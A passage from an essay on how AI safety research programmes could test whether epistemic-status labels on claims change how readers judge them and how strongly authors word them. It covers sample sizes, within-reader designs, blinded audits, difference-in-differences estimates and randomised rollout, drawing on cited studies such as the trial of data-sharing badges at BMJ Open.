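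Few AI safety programmes could recruit 785 specialists, so one option is to look only for larger effects. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, gives 100 readers per group as the number needed to detect an effect of d = 0.4. But groups that size would miss a real effect of 0.2 about 70% of the time, and the programme might wrongly conclude that its labels do nothing. By Brysbaert's figures, showing that an effect is smaller than 0.2 in either direction takes 430 readers per group.

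A better option is to show each reader both labelled and unlabelled claims, because differences between readers then matter less. If a reader's ratings of the two kinds of claim are moderately correlated, Brysbaert's required sample for an effect of d = 0.4 falls from 200 people in total to 52, and for d = 0.2 it is about 200. Different readers should see the label on different claims, so that nobody reads the same claim twice. Because every reader sees some labels, this design can't measure how labels affect neighbouring claims. Measuring that still requires a separate group who see no labels.

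Several programmes could also run the same trial and pool their readers, or recruit technical people from nearby fields. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* gives some support for using outsiders. Beginners correctly predicted the outcome for 69% of claims and more experienced people for 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. Outsiders might still react differently from specialists to a word like "scaffold", so the programme should include as many specialists as it can and report their answers separately.

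A pilot with 20 readers is worth running to check whether people notice the label and understand the questions, but it is nearly useless for estimating the size of the effect, as Brysbaert warns.

### A blinded audit of authors

To test whether labels change what authors write, the programme needs independent raters to compare how strongly papers word their claims with the evidence for them, using papers from before and after it adopted the scheme. Someone first removes the labels, dates and names, because a rater who sees "conjecture" may judge the next sentence more leniently. Cautious words such as "we predict" stay in because they are part of the prose being rated.

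One group of raters then reads only the claims and decides how much evidence each would need. Another group reads only the methods and results and decides how much evidence there is. Both groups could use Li's ladder of evidence, and the gap between their ratings would be the size of the overclaim. Because the second group doesn't see the claims, confident wording in them can't make the evidence look stronger.

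Each item needs several raters. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes work by Marcoci and colleagues on the standards that US intelligence agencies set for their reports. Single raters applied the standards unreliably, and a dependable assessment required at least three.

Even a perfectly blinded audit can mislead if the programme adopted labels because it was already careful. Suppose raters assess 200 claims from programmes that adopted labels and 200 from programmes that didn't, in each of two periods:

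| | Overstated before | Overstated after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes that adopted labels | 60 (30%) | 40 (20%) | −10 points |
| Programmes that did not | 90 (45%) | 80 (40%) | −5 points |

Adopters were 20 points ahead in the second period, but 15 points of that gap existed before they adopted labels. They improved by 10 points between the periods, while the other programmes improved by five without labels. The best estimate of the labels' effect is therefore an improvement of five points, with a 95% interval from 18 points better to 8 points worse. Detecting a true effect of five points with 80% power would take about 2,700 claims in each of the four groups, and more if claims from the same paper tend to be overstated together.

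Overstatement can fall without labels. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) describes such a fall after researchers had drawn attention to the problem. If a programme starts an audit when it adopts labels, the audit itself could reduce overstatement, because authors who know that someone is checking may take more care.

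The most reliable test is to assign labels at random. A programme with 20 projects could draw lots to choose ten that start labelling this year, start the other ten next year, and audit all 20 in the meantime. Research on badges for data sharing shows how much random assignment can matter. After the journal *Psychological Science* began awarding badges, the share of its papers with open data rose from 1.5% to 39%. *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020) reports a later trial at a medical journal, in which a random half of the participating authors were offered badges. Data sharing was almost identical in the two groups, at 2 of 57 papers with the offer and 2 of 54 without it.

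Their trial was also too small to show whether offering badges increases data sharing. They had planned for 171 papers per group, but recruitment was slow and they randomised only 80. The odds of sharing data with a badge on offer could have been anywhere from a tenth to nine times the odds without one. A trial with ten projects in each group would probably be too small as well, so a programme that runs one should publish its ratings in a form that others can combine with their own.
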